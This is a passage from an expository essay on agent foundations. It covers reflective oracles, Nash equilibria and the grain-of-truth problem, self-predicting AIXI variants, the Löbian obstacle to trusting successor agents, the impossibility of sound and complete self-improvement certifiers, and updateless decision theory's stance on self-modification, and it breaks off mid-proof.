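In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz used the same theorem to obtain a probability function that applies to statements about its own values. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence. Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They added a symbol P to the language and looked for an assignment of probabilities to all its sentences that P could describe correctly. They required that if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

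Here the set-valued map takes an assignment to the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to these facts about the original assignment. An average of such assignments also gives these facts probability 1, so the set is convex. A fixed point is an assignment that gives probability 1 to these facts about itself.

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below ½", which also caused trouble for FixDT. No probability above or below ½ is consistent, for the same reason as before, but the function P can give G a probability of exactly ½. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but only ½ to the statement that P(G) is below ½. Like a machine with a reflective oracle, P can determine its own probabilities to any precision but not always exactly.

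### From causal decision theory to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use their oracle to build causal decision theorists. Each agent has a machine W that takes an action as its input and simulates what would happen. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1 and utilities run from 0 to 1. The agent constructs another machine, E, that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions according to W. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about E with a threshold of ½ and takes whichever action the oracle answers.

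For example, suppose action 0 yields $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 yields $15, with a utility of 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If there are more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

This agent avoids the five-and-ten problem because W gives a result for each action, including the one the agent won't take. But someone has to supply W, which means deciding beforehand what depends on the agent's action.

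When several of these agents share a world, each agent's W contains the other agents. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, heads is worth y and tails 1 − y, so E outputs 1 with probability y. For the second, heads is worth 1 − x and tails x, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

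The first player therefore asks whether y is above ½, and the second asks whether 1 − x is above ½. Together, the two players behave like the contrary machine. If y were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, 1 − x would be 0, and the second player would always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming y is below ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so y is ½. Because the second player is then randomizing, 1 − x must also be ½.

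The randomness in both players' choices comes from the oracle, not from a coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this result to ratifiability. Against an accurate predictor, a definite choice of heads gives the agent a reason to switch to tails, but an even mixture gives it no reason to change. The man in Damascus had no convenient way to randomize, whereas here the agent's act is the oracle's random answer.

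Other games have several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash. In equilibrium, both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses a side at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If the oracle produces the random equilibrium, the drivers crash half the time, although each knows the other's probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

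In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so these agents, like other causal decision theorists, defect even against exact copies of themselves.

### The grain of truth problem

So far the agents have known the game and one another's programs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn. The players repeat a game indefinitely, begin with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes's rule, and always do what is best given their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do.

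This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player starts with a list of strategies and gives each a positive probability. A player's best response to that mixture may not be on the other players' lists. They could add it, but that would change their beliefs and so their own best responses, which might then be missing from the first player's list. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the solution has to be a fixed point, a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of this kind.

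Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round (or forever), but defect permanently after that round or once anyone defects. If a player is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies, then the best response is also in the set. But this set covers only one game and few of the possible strategies in it. The set of all computable strategies is far larger, but the best response to a mixture of them is generally not computable.

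*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses the class of all strategies that machines with a particular reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy, and it also includes best responses, because a machine can use the oracle to determine which of two actions is better.

Some machines never stop, so they don't define a complete strategy. The oracle completes their strategies by assigning the missing probabilities. If a machine outputs 1 with a probability of 0.3, outputs 0 with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns it a definite probability of outputting 1, between 0.3 and 0.5. A machine can then combine all the completed strategies into a single mixture that gives each one some weight.

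### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their set of strategies fails one of the conditions. That condition requires the set to contain, for every randomizing strategy in it, a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing strategy plays with more than some minimum probability.

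Their counterexample uses another diagonal argument. The machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in round t a strategy asks the oracle what machine t would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic machine therefore differs from this strategy in the round that bears its number. But the strategy is itself one of the machines, so in the round that bears its own number it asks the oracle about itself and has to act at random.

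Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. Players who maximize expected utility randomize only when two actions are exactly equally good, and a small random change in the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. In matching pennies, the players would then stop randomizing and could not both predict each other and respond well.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can create the exact ties the players need. Machines that never stop have some weight in each player's beliefs, and the oracle determines how to complete them, so it can adjust the beliefs until two actions are equally good. This answers the objection within the model, but it makes the solution look less natural, because part of what the players believe comes from the need for a fixed point rather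 than from evidence or their priors.

### Which games the solution covers

Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence in two settings. One is the setting Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the game, repeat it forever and see one another's moves. If the game is computable and the players' beliefs cover the whole set of strategies, then for any ε > 0 their play eventually resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

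The other setting allows any computable game with any number of players. The game need not repeat, players may see only part of what happens, and at first they need not know the rules or even that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here because they may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and never find out otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

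The strategies in this second result are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. The halting problem can be solved in the same weak sense by guessing that a program never stops and changing the guess if it does. Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, and some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, but Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one is.

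### Agents that predict their own actions

Similar ideas apply to AIXI, an idealized learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers contains an agent like it. It treats its actions as coming from outside the world, as Alexei's do when he plays his video game.

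Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a simple remedy in which AIXI uses its usual method to predict its actions and observations jointly. When the environment just repeats the agent's latest action back to it, there are some sequences of actions for which the predictor never reliably learns this rule. Those sequences are not computable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the problem, because its own behavior is among the possibilities it considers.

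Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its future actions from its past behavior and chooses only its next action, assuming it will then act as predicted. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's true policy is one of those it considers, but did not construct a set of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies available to machines with a reflective oracle form such a set. The agent can therefore give positive probability to the policy it is following, even though that policy depends on its beliefs about itself.

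Consistent beliefs can still lead to bad choices. Suppose that enrolling in a course has a utility of −2 and attending it has a utility of 10. An agent that thinks it has only a 10% chance of attending if it enrolls values enrollment at 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so it doesn't enroll. If it did enroll, it would attend, because attending would then be the best action. An agent that planned two steps ahead would see this, but one that plans only one step ahead never enrolls, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

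Meulemans and colleagues prove that such failures can be permanent. For any fixed number of steps that the agent plans ahead, there is a computable environment and a simplicity-based prior for which the agent never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. This happens even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

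### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is a single predictor that averages the predictions of many machines, all of which can consult an oracle about the predictor itself. The oracle answers questions of the form "after this history, does the predictor give a probability above p that the next bit is 1 (or 0)?" As before, it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for every suitable prior, but they don't know whether there is only one.

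| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | any machine | one shared predictor |
| Machines that never stop | the oracle completes their probabilities | the missing probability is left out |
| Agents' priors | can differ | must be the same |
| Questions per action | unlimited | limited in advance |
| Planning | can extend infinitely far ahead | a finite number of steps, approximately |

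The inductor is closer to ordinary machine learning, in which a trained model makes the predictions. It also stays closer to the prior, because the oracle doesn't assign made-up outputs to machines that never stop. However, the inductor's agents can only approximate the best plan, and they must all start with the same prior.

With either device, Meulemans and colleagues build agents that reason evidentially. Because these agents predict their own actions together with everything else, deciding to cooperate can be evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. Two copies can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues. A prior that favors simplicity encourages this, since a world with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than a world with two unrelated programs.

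But the outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs. In one example from Meulemans and colleagues, each agent cares only about the current round and gives some initial weight to the hypothesis that the other player's move always matches its own. The agents end up cooperating if this weight is above a certain threshold and defecting if it is below. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that in any environment, any combination of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent might believe that any change in its behavior would be disastrous, and as long as it never tries one, it won't observe anything that contradicts this belief.

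### Who chooses the fixed point

A FixDT agent picks the self-fulfilling belief with the highest expected utility. An agent with a reflective oracle can't choose this way, because the oracle already determines the fixed point. If both drivers would prefer to keep left but their oracle predicts that both will keep right, each of them does best by keeping right. The theory explains how agents can have matching beliefs about what they will do, but it gives them no way to coordinate on a better fixed point.

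The agreement also depends on sharing an oracle. Suppose one driver's oracle predicts everyone keeps left and the other driver's predicts everyone keeps right. Each oracle could be correct about drivers who use it, but these two drivers would crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, but suggest it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself, because it can reasonably use one oracle for all its beliefs.

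The agents also have unlimited computing power. They are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them, but with no guaranteed limit on how long a good approximation takes. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but they consider the assumption of unlimited computing power its most serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement. An agent that can already work out everything its hypotheses imply has little reason to want a faster successor or a better algorithm. The theory therefore doesn't cover how an agent with limited resources should judge a successor that can reason further than it can.

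An agent that predicts itself accurately can still disapprove of how it makes decisions. For example, a causal decision theorist with a reflective oracle would want to become a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor examined it.

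## Why an agent cannot simply prove that its successor is right

An agent with limited computing time has a reason to build a successor that can work out more than it can. But the agent can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. MIRI uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

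The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust its successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use the most obvious reason.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal G and a theory T that includes Peano arithmetic (PA). It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that if the agent does b, the goal is achieved. The agent considers building a successor with the same goal, theory and decision rule but a faster processor.

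1. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G.
2. To approve the plan, it needs a proof that the successor's action will achieve G, whichever action that turns out to be.
3. It therefore needs □(b → G) → (b → G) for each possible action, where □ means "provable in T".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.

So the agent can rely on the successor's proof about b only if T proves the same claim without assuming that the successor's proofs are right, and proving such claims is the work the agent wanted to delegate. A theory that includes the principle "whatever this theory proves is true" doesn't help, because it would prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, every φ, including 0 = 1.

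The agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds, so it is not reflectively consistent with respect to its own rule. The argument doesn't depend on the successor being faster.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has verified a sentence A. An assistant searches for proofs in the same theory and reports that it has found one. The machine learns only that A is provable, so it must still check the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will end. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can never act on it, even if a short argument shows that the proof exists.

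Letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable, just as it would on a proof of A, is an obvious repair, but Weaver points out two cases it doesn't cover. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Or it might prove that every instance of a general claim is provable, without being able to prove the general claim.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always take this last step, from "each instance is provable" to "all instances are true". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) be the sentence "the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove that every instance is provable, because if n encodes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n), and if n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could take the last step, it would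 prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent theory of this kind by Gödel's second theorem.

Complete trust could also be dangerous. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a "procrastination paradox" about an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point. If it leaves the button alone today, tomorrow's version will either press it or find a proof that a later version will. An agent that trusts such proofs concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

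### Theories of decreasing strength

Löb's theorem concerns a theory's claims about its own soundness, but a theory can safely assert that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ is formed from T₁ in the same way, and T₃ from T₂.

| Agent | Its theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | one that uses T₂ |
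| First successor | T₂ | one that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | one that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | none that uses T₀ |

The original agent knows that its successor will take an action b only if T₂ proves b → G. T₃ includes the principle that T₂ proves only truths, so the original agent can conclude that b → G holds for any action b the successor takes, including building a successor of its own. The third successor uses PA, which contains no such principle, so it cannot use this argument to trust a successor of its own.

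Starting with T₁₀₀ only postpones the end to the hundredth successor. One can also combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory, T_ω. An agent that uses T_ω can choose a successor that uses any theory on the list, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice limits the number of later generations. Theories stronger than T_ω have the same problem, because every descending sequence of ordinal numbers is finite.

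The chain also gives each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent and T₂ doesn't, so the original agent would accept a plan whose success depends on that fact, but its successor would not. A program that kept improving its hardware and search methods would accept fewer mathematical truths after every improvement.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains a sequence of theories in which trust never runs out. Call them U₀, U₁, U₂, …. Each consists of PA and one extra axiom:

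Uₙ: if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory that is enough for most of mathematics. Checking whether a particular number encodes a proof of a contradiction from ZF is a finite calculation. If ZF is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

If a theory is consistent, its proofs that something never happens can be trusted, provided that a calculation would reveal any counterexample. Suppose Uₙ₊₁ proved that a simulated reactor never overheats, when in fact it overheats at step 900. Calculating the first 900 steps would give a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that the reactor does overheat, so Uₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent.

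Every theory in the sequence is consistent if ZF is, even though the sequence looks as if it should collapse. Suppose that U₅, for example, were inconsistent. ZF could prove this, because the proof of a contradiction in U₅ can be checked. But ZF can also prove that U₅ would be consistent if ZF were not. In that case some number m above 5 would encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so the extra axiom of Uₘ would have no effect and Uₘ would be as reliable as PA. The extra axiom of Uₘ₋₁ would then be true, and so on back to U₅. From these two results, ZF could prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

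The guarantee doesn't cover goals such as "find a cure eventually", because consistency is too weak for them. It also depends on the consistency of ZF, which is unrelated to the agent's task. No agent in the sequence can prove that all the theories are consistent, because that would include proving its own theory consistent.

The other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory, P. P is PA with a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, plus the principle that if P proves a statement about κ, and κ is above 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The agent acts only if P proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps.

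Suppose the agent considers a successor that follows the same rule and will take over after one step. The successor will act only if P proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. If κ is above 0, the agent can use the extra principle to conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The agent itself checks the one step before the handover, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. In both cases, the agent can approve the successor.

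A comment in the online discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that this chain need not end, because the agents can always build successors like themselves. They never discover anything about κ, so no late successor finds out that κ is smaller than the number of generations so far. Each agent counts its κ steps from its own starting point.

The theorems of P are true whatever number κ stands for, so someone outside the system can conclude that such an agent will stay safe forever. The agent can prove only that nothing will go wrong for some unspecified number of steps. It must also be able to divide its goal into steps. These agents are satisficers, which accept any action with a suitable proof. The same comment describes a "meliorizer", which looks for improvements on a fallback plan, as the next kind of agent that can provably build successors like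 itself, and calls a true maximizer untenable.

Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. A implies "A is assertible", but "A is assertible" doesn't imply A. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine may act whenever it proves that A is assertible, it can rely on its assistant, which resolves both of the difficult cases. For instance, the machine can conclude that A is assertible from "A is true or A is provable", because each alternative implies it.

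Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, so the machine's trust is well placed. But the machine must act on A without being able to conclude that A is true, and the proof that this is safe comes from outside its system. For sentences that mention assertibility, Weaver also has to give up the law that every sentence is true or false.

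### Löb-safe logics

Philosophers and economists often describe agents with logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that many of these logics contain everything the proof of Löb's theorem requires except a self-referring sentence. They assume that the agent knows every theorem and draws the consequences of what it knows. They also include *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. This principle corresponds to inner necessitation for □.

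If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then φ", Löb's theorem holds for K or B, and these systems become inconsistent:

| Logic | Subject | Principles that cause the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | whatever she knows is true; if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't |
| S4, Jaakko Hintikka's logic | knowledge | whatever she knows is true; positive introspection |
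| KD45 | belief | she never believes a contradiction; positive introspection |
| Kraus and Lehmann's logic | both | versions of these principles for knowledge and for belief |

In S5, positive introspection follows from the two principles in the table, so it isn't a separate axiom. In S4 and S5, the agent knows that Kφ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem she therefore knows every φ, and since whatever she knows is true, every φ is true. KD45 also fails, even though it doesn't assume that beliefs are true. Because the agent never believes a contradiction, the sentence "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, so she believes it. By Löb's theorem, she then believes that 0 = 1.

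One could save these logics by leaving out self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach objects that people understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use one to define common knowledge: a fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. But a logic could allow harmless definitions like this one, in which knowledge appears only positively, and still exclude sentences like "if I know this sentence, then φ", in which knowledge is the condition of an "if".

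Ahrenbach's two proposed logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, along with the principle that if an agent doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it. They keep the principles that whatever she knows is true and that she never believes a contradiction. In place of introspection, one logic requires that if she believes φ, her beliefs don't rule out that she knows φ. The other requires only that her knowledge doesn't rule this out.

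Giving up introspection is a modest price in itself, since people often know things without being sure that they know them. It has a cost in games, because FairBot's cooperation with its copies depends on Löb's theorem, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate. But for knowledge the price doesn't buy consistency. Let λ be the sentence "I don't know λ":

1. Suppose the agent knows λ. Then λ is true, so she doesn't know λ, which is a contradiction. So she doesn't know λ.
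2. This is what λ states, so λ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so she knows λ, which contradicts step 1.

The argument never uses introspection, so both of Ahrenbach's logics become inconsistent if they allow λ. "Löb-safe" means only that one can't derive Löb's theorem in them. The inconsistency comes from combining "whatever she knows is true" with "she knows every theorem", and an agent that wants to trust its successor's proofs needs something very like that combination. Weaver's system contains a counterpart of λ, "this sentence is not assertible", but stays consistent because it drops the inference from "assertible" to "true".

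### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

The agent has difficulty trusting proofs, so it might instead run an automatic test on each proposed successor and accept those that pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on all such tests.

They give each program p a score J(p), which is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Program q is a strict improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A *certifier* is a program V that takes any pair p and q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept the change from p to q or 0 to reject it.

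**Theorem.** There is no certifier V that meets both of these conditions for all programs p and q:

- **Soundness.** If V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- **Completeness.** If J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that uses its own source code to calculate V(p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects q. If V accepts q, V has accepted a change that is no improvement. If V rejects q, V has rejected a real improvement.

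The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Henry Rice's theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. But their proof also constructs a specific program that defeats the certifier.

They extend the argument to a program that searches a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement, if there is one. The list can begin with a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. If the searcher picks the first program, that program outputs 0 and fails; otherwise it outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

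Randomness doesn't help a certifier either. If a randomized certifier's chance of error is at most one third on every pair, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be the certifier that the theorem rules out. Keeping the certifier's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

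### Checks that remain possible

The theorem excludes only tests that are both sound and complete for all programs. An agent could have a sound test by rejecting every change, or a complete one by accepting every change. A more useful test accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, rewrites its code only when it has such a proof. This test is sound if the proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that the test must then miss infinitely many real improvements.

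Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, presents a working system in which every change to a programming language's interpreter must come with a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that existing behavior stays the same. This is easier than proving that the change is an improvement. One accepted change makes a number at the start of an expression mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The acceptance rule itself can change, but only if a checker one level up approves, so, as in the chain from T₃ to T₀, no level approves changes to itself.

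Time limits can also avoid the problem. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the tester considers a fixed number of candidates. Moser and colleagues prove that the tester can then simulate every candidate and find an improvement in the limited score whenever one exists. The tester itself takes more than T steps, so a candidate that tries to simulate it runs out of time and scores 0.

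But improvement in the limited score may not be real improvement. In one of their constructions, each new program becomes fast at one more task and gives up on another that its predecessor solved slowly. With six tasks, the scores are:

| Program | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 4 |
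| After three changes | 3 | 3 |

The tester accepts every change, although the program ends up solving half as many tasks. None of the programs is trying to fool the tester. A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

Systems in use rely on these limited tests. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that when coding agents edit their own code, an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its later versions will improve.

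Extra information about the candidates can also make a finite test conclusive. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies when an agent that has learned a rule from a teacher can safely stop asking questions. Suppose the agent knows that the rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The rules "use the last two digits" and "use the third digit from the end" give the same answers for 3, 5 and 6 but different answers for 1, so asking about 3, 5 and 6 is not enough. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 identifies any such rule. Lu proves that no general procedure can find a sufficient list of questions for arbitrary programs, even with only two candidates, though a correct list is easy to use once someone supplies it.

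### Self-trust and computability

The Löbian obstacle and the theorem about certifiers both rely on self-reference, but removing one would leave the other in place. An agent with a halting oracle, like the one in Slepnev's model, could find the score J of any ordinary program, which would give it a perfect certifier for those programs. But if it acted only on proofs in T, it still couldn't prove that whatever T proves is true. An agent with Weaver's system could rely on its successor's proofs, but a certifier that accepted only proven improvements would still miss infinitely many improvements.

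Time limits also affect the two problems differently. They stop the program from simulating its tester, but Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, as Critch showed with FairBot.

The Löbian obstacle depends on the agent's demand for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would approve of successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would approve of such successors.

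## When an updateless agent has no wish to modify itself

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. They study this in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. It seems to have little reason to bind its later versions, because they already do what it would have bound them to do. But nobody seems to have published a proof of this before *Understanding Trust*.

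### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in 2009. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this.

Before the toss, paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the result of the toss into account, so both refuse. Before the toss, however, each would have spent up to $45 to become an agent that pays. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem only the causal theorist wants to change, but here both do, so neither theory tiles.

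An updateless agent pays. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian calculation about the agent's possible selves, in which the self who sees heads gives up $10 because the self who sees tails gains more. They make a similar point about threats. A state may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but retaliating would harm the state too, and after an attack a causal or evidential agent would see no reason to do it. Such an agent can't make the threat credible unless it can bind itself first.

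### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's original theory, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation separately. Let Aₒ be the set of actions available after observation o, let u be the agent's utility, and let E be the expected value according to the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before observing anything. The agent's policy is π\*, and

π\*(o) = the action a in Aₒ that maximizes E(u | π\*(o) = a)

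UDT 1.1, from 2010, chooses the whole policy at once. If Π is the set of all policies, then

π\* = the policy π in Π that maximizes E(u | π\* = π)

Each formula defines the agent's policy on the left-hand side and refers to it on the right, using the agent's own name for whatever policy it has. Demski and colleagues point out that quines make such a definition possible. Given a prior, the agent can calculate the right-hand side without first knowing which policy will result. But the prior includes beliefs about the agent's own choices, which are accurate only if they match the choices the formula produces.

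In a problem with two buttons, more than one belief can match what the agent does. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that it is on its second turn, and presses a button again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be its prior probability that the other press is red, and suppose that it doesn't treat one press as evidence about the other. Pressing green then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) dollars, and pressing red has an expected payoff of 5q dollars.

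| Probability that the other press is red | Value of green | Value of red | UDT 1.0 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9.00 | $0.50 | green |
| ⅔ | $3.33 | $3.33 | either |
| 0.9 | $1.00 | $4.50 | red |

If q is above ⅔ on both turns, UDT 1.0 presses red twice. It gets $5 when it could have had $10, and its belief that it would press red turns out to be right. The worse fixed point sustains itself, as in Skyrms's Nice Demon problem.

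UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing all four policies. Pressing green on both turns is worth $10, more than any other policy, so UDT 1.1 presses green. UDT 1.0 would also press green if the two turns looked identical to the agent, because a single entry in its policy would then cover both.

### What an edit changes

To prove results about self-modification, Demski and colleagues need a way to compare an agent that edits itself with one that doesn't. They treat a policy as a list of entries, each pairing an observation, which includes memories, with an action. A self-modifying action replaces some of the entries, and it has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or make the same movements without changing the circuits.

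The *effective policy*, written eff(π), is the policy without self-modification that produces the same outward behavior as π. Suppose a robot's policy is to walk home in the evening, but also to rewire itself in the morning so that it takes the bus instead. Under its effective policy, it pretends to rewire itself in the morning and takes the bus in the evening. One gets eff(π) by replacing each self-modifying action with a pretend version and writing the changes it would have made directly into the policy. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single policy, which rules out edits that undo one another forever. Since an effective policy contains no self-modification, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).

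### Two short proofs

An environment could make any agent want to change by punishing it for how it thinks. Demski and colleagues consider a problem fair if it punishes agents for walking east but unfair if it punishes them for being written in C++, and their first assumption expresses this idea.

Under **policy fairness**, a policy's value depends only on its effective behavior. If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂).

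**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

1. Take any self-modifying policy π. Because eff(π) = eff(eff(π)), the policies π and eff(π) have the same effective behavior.
2. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility.
3. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, π cannot be better than every policy without self-modification.

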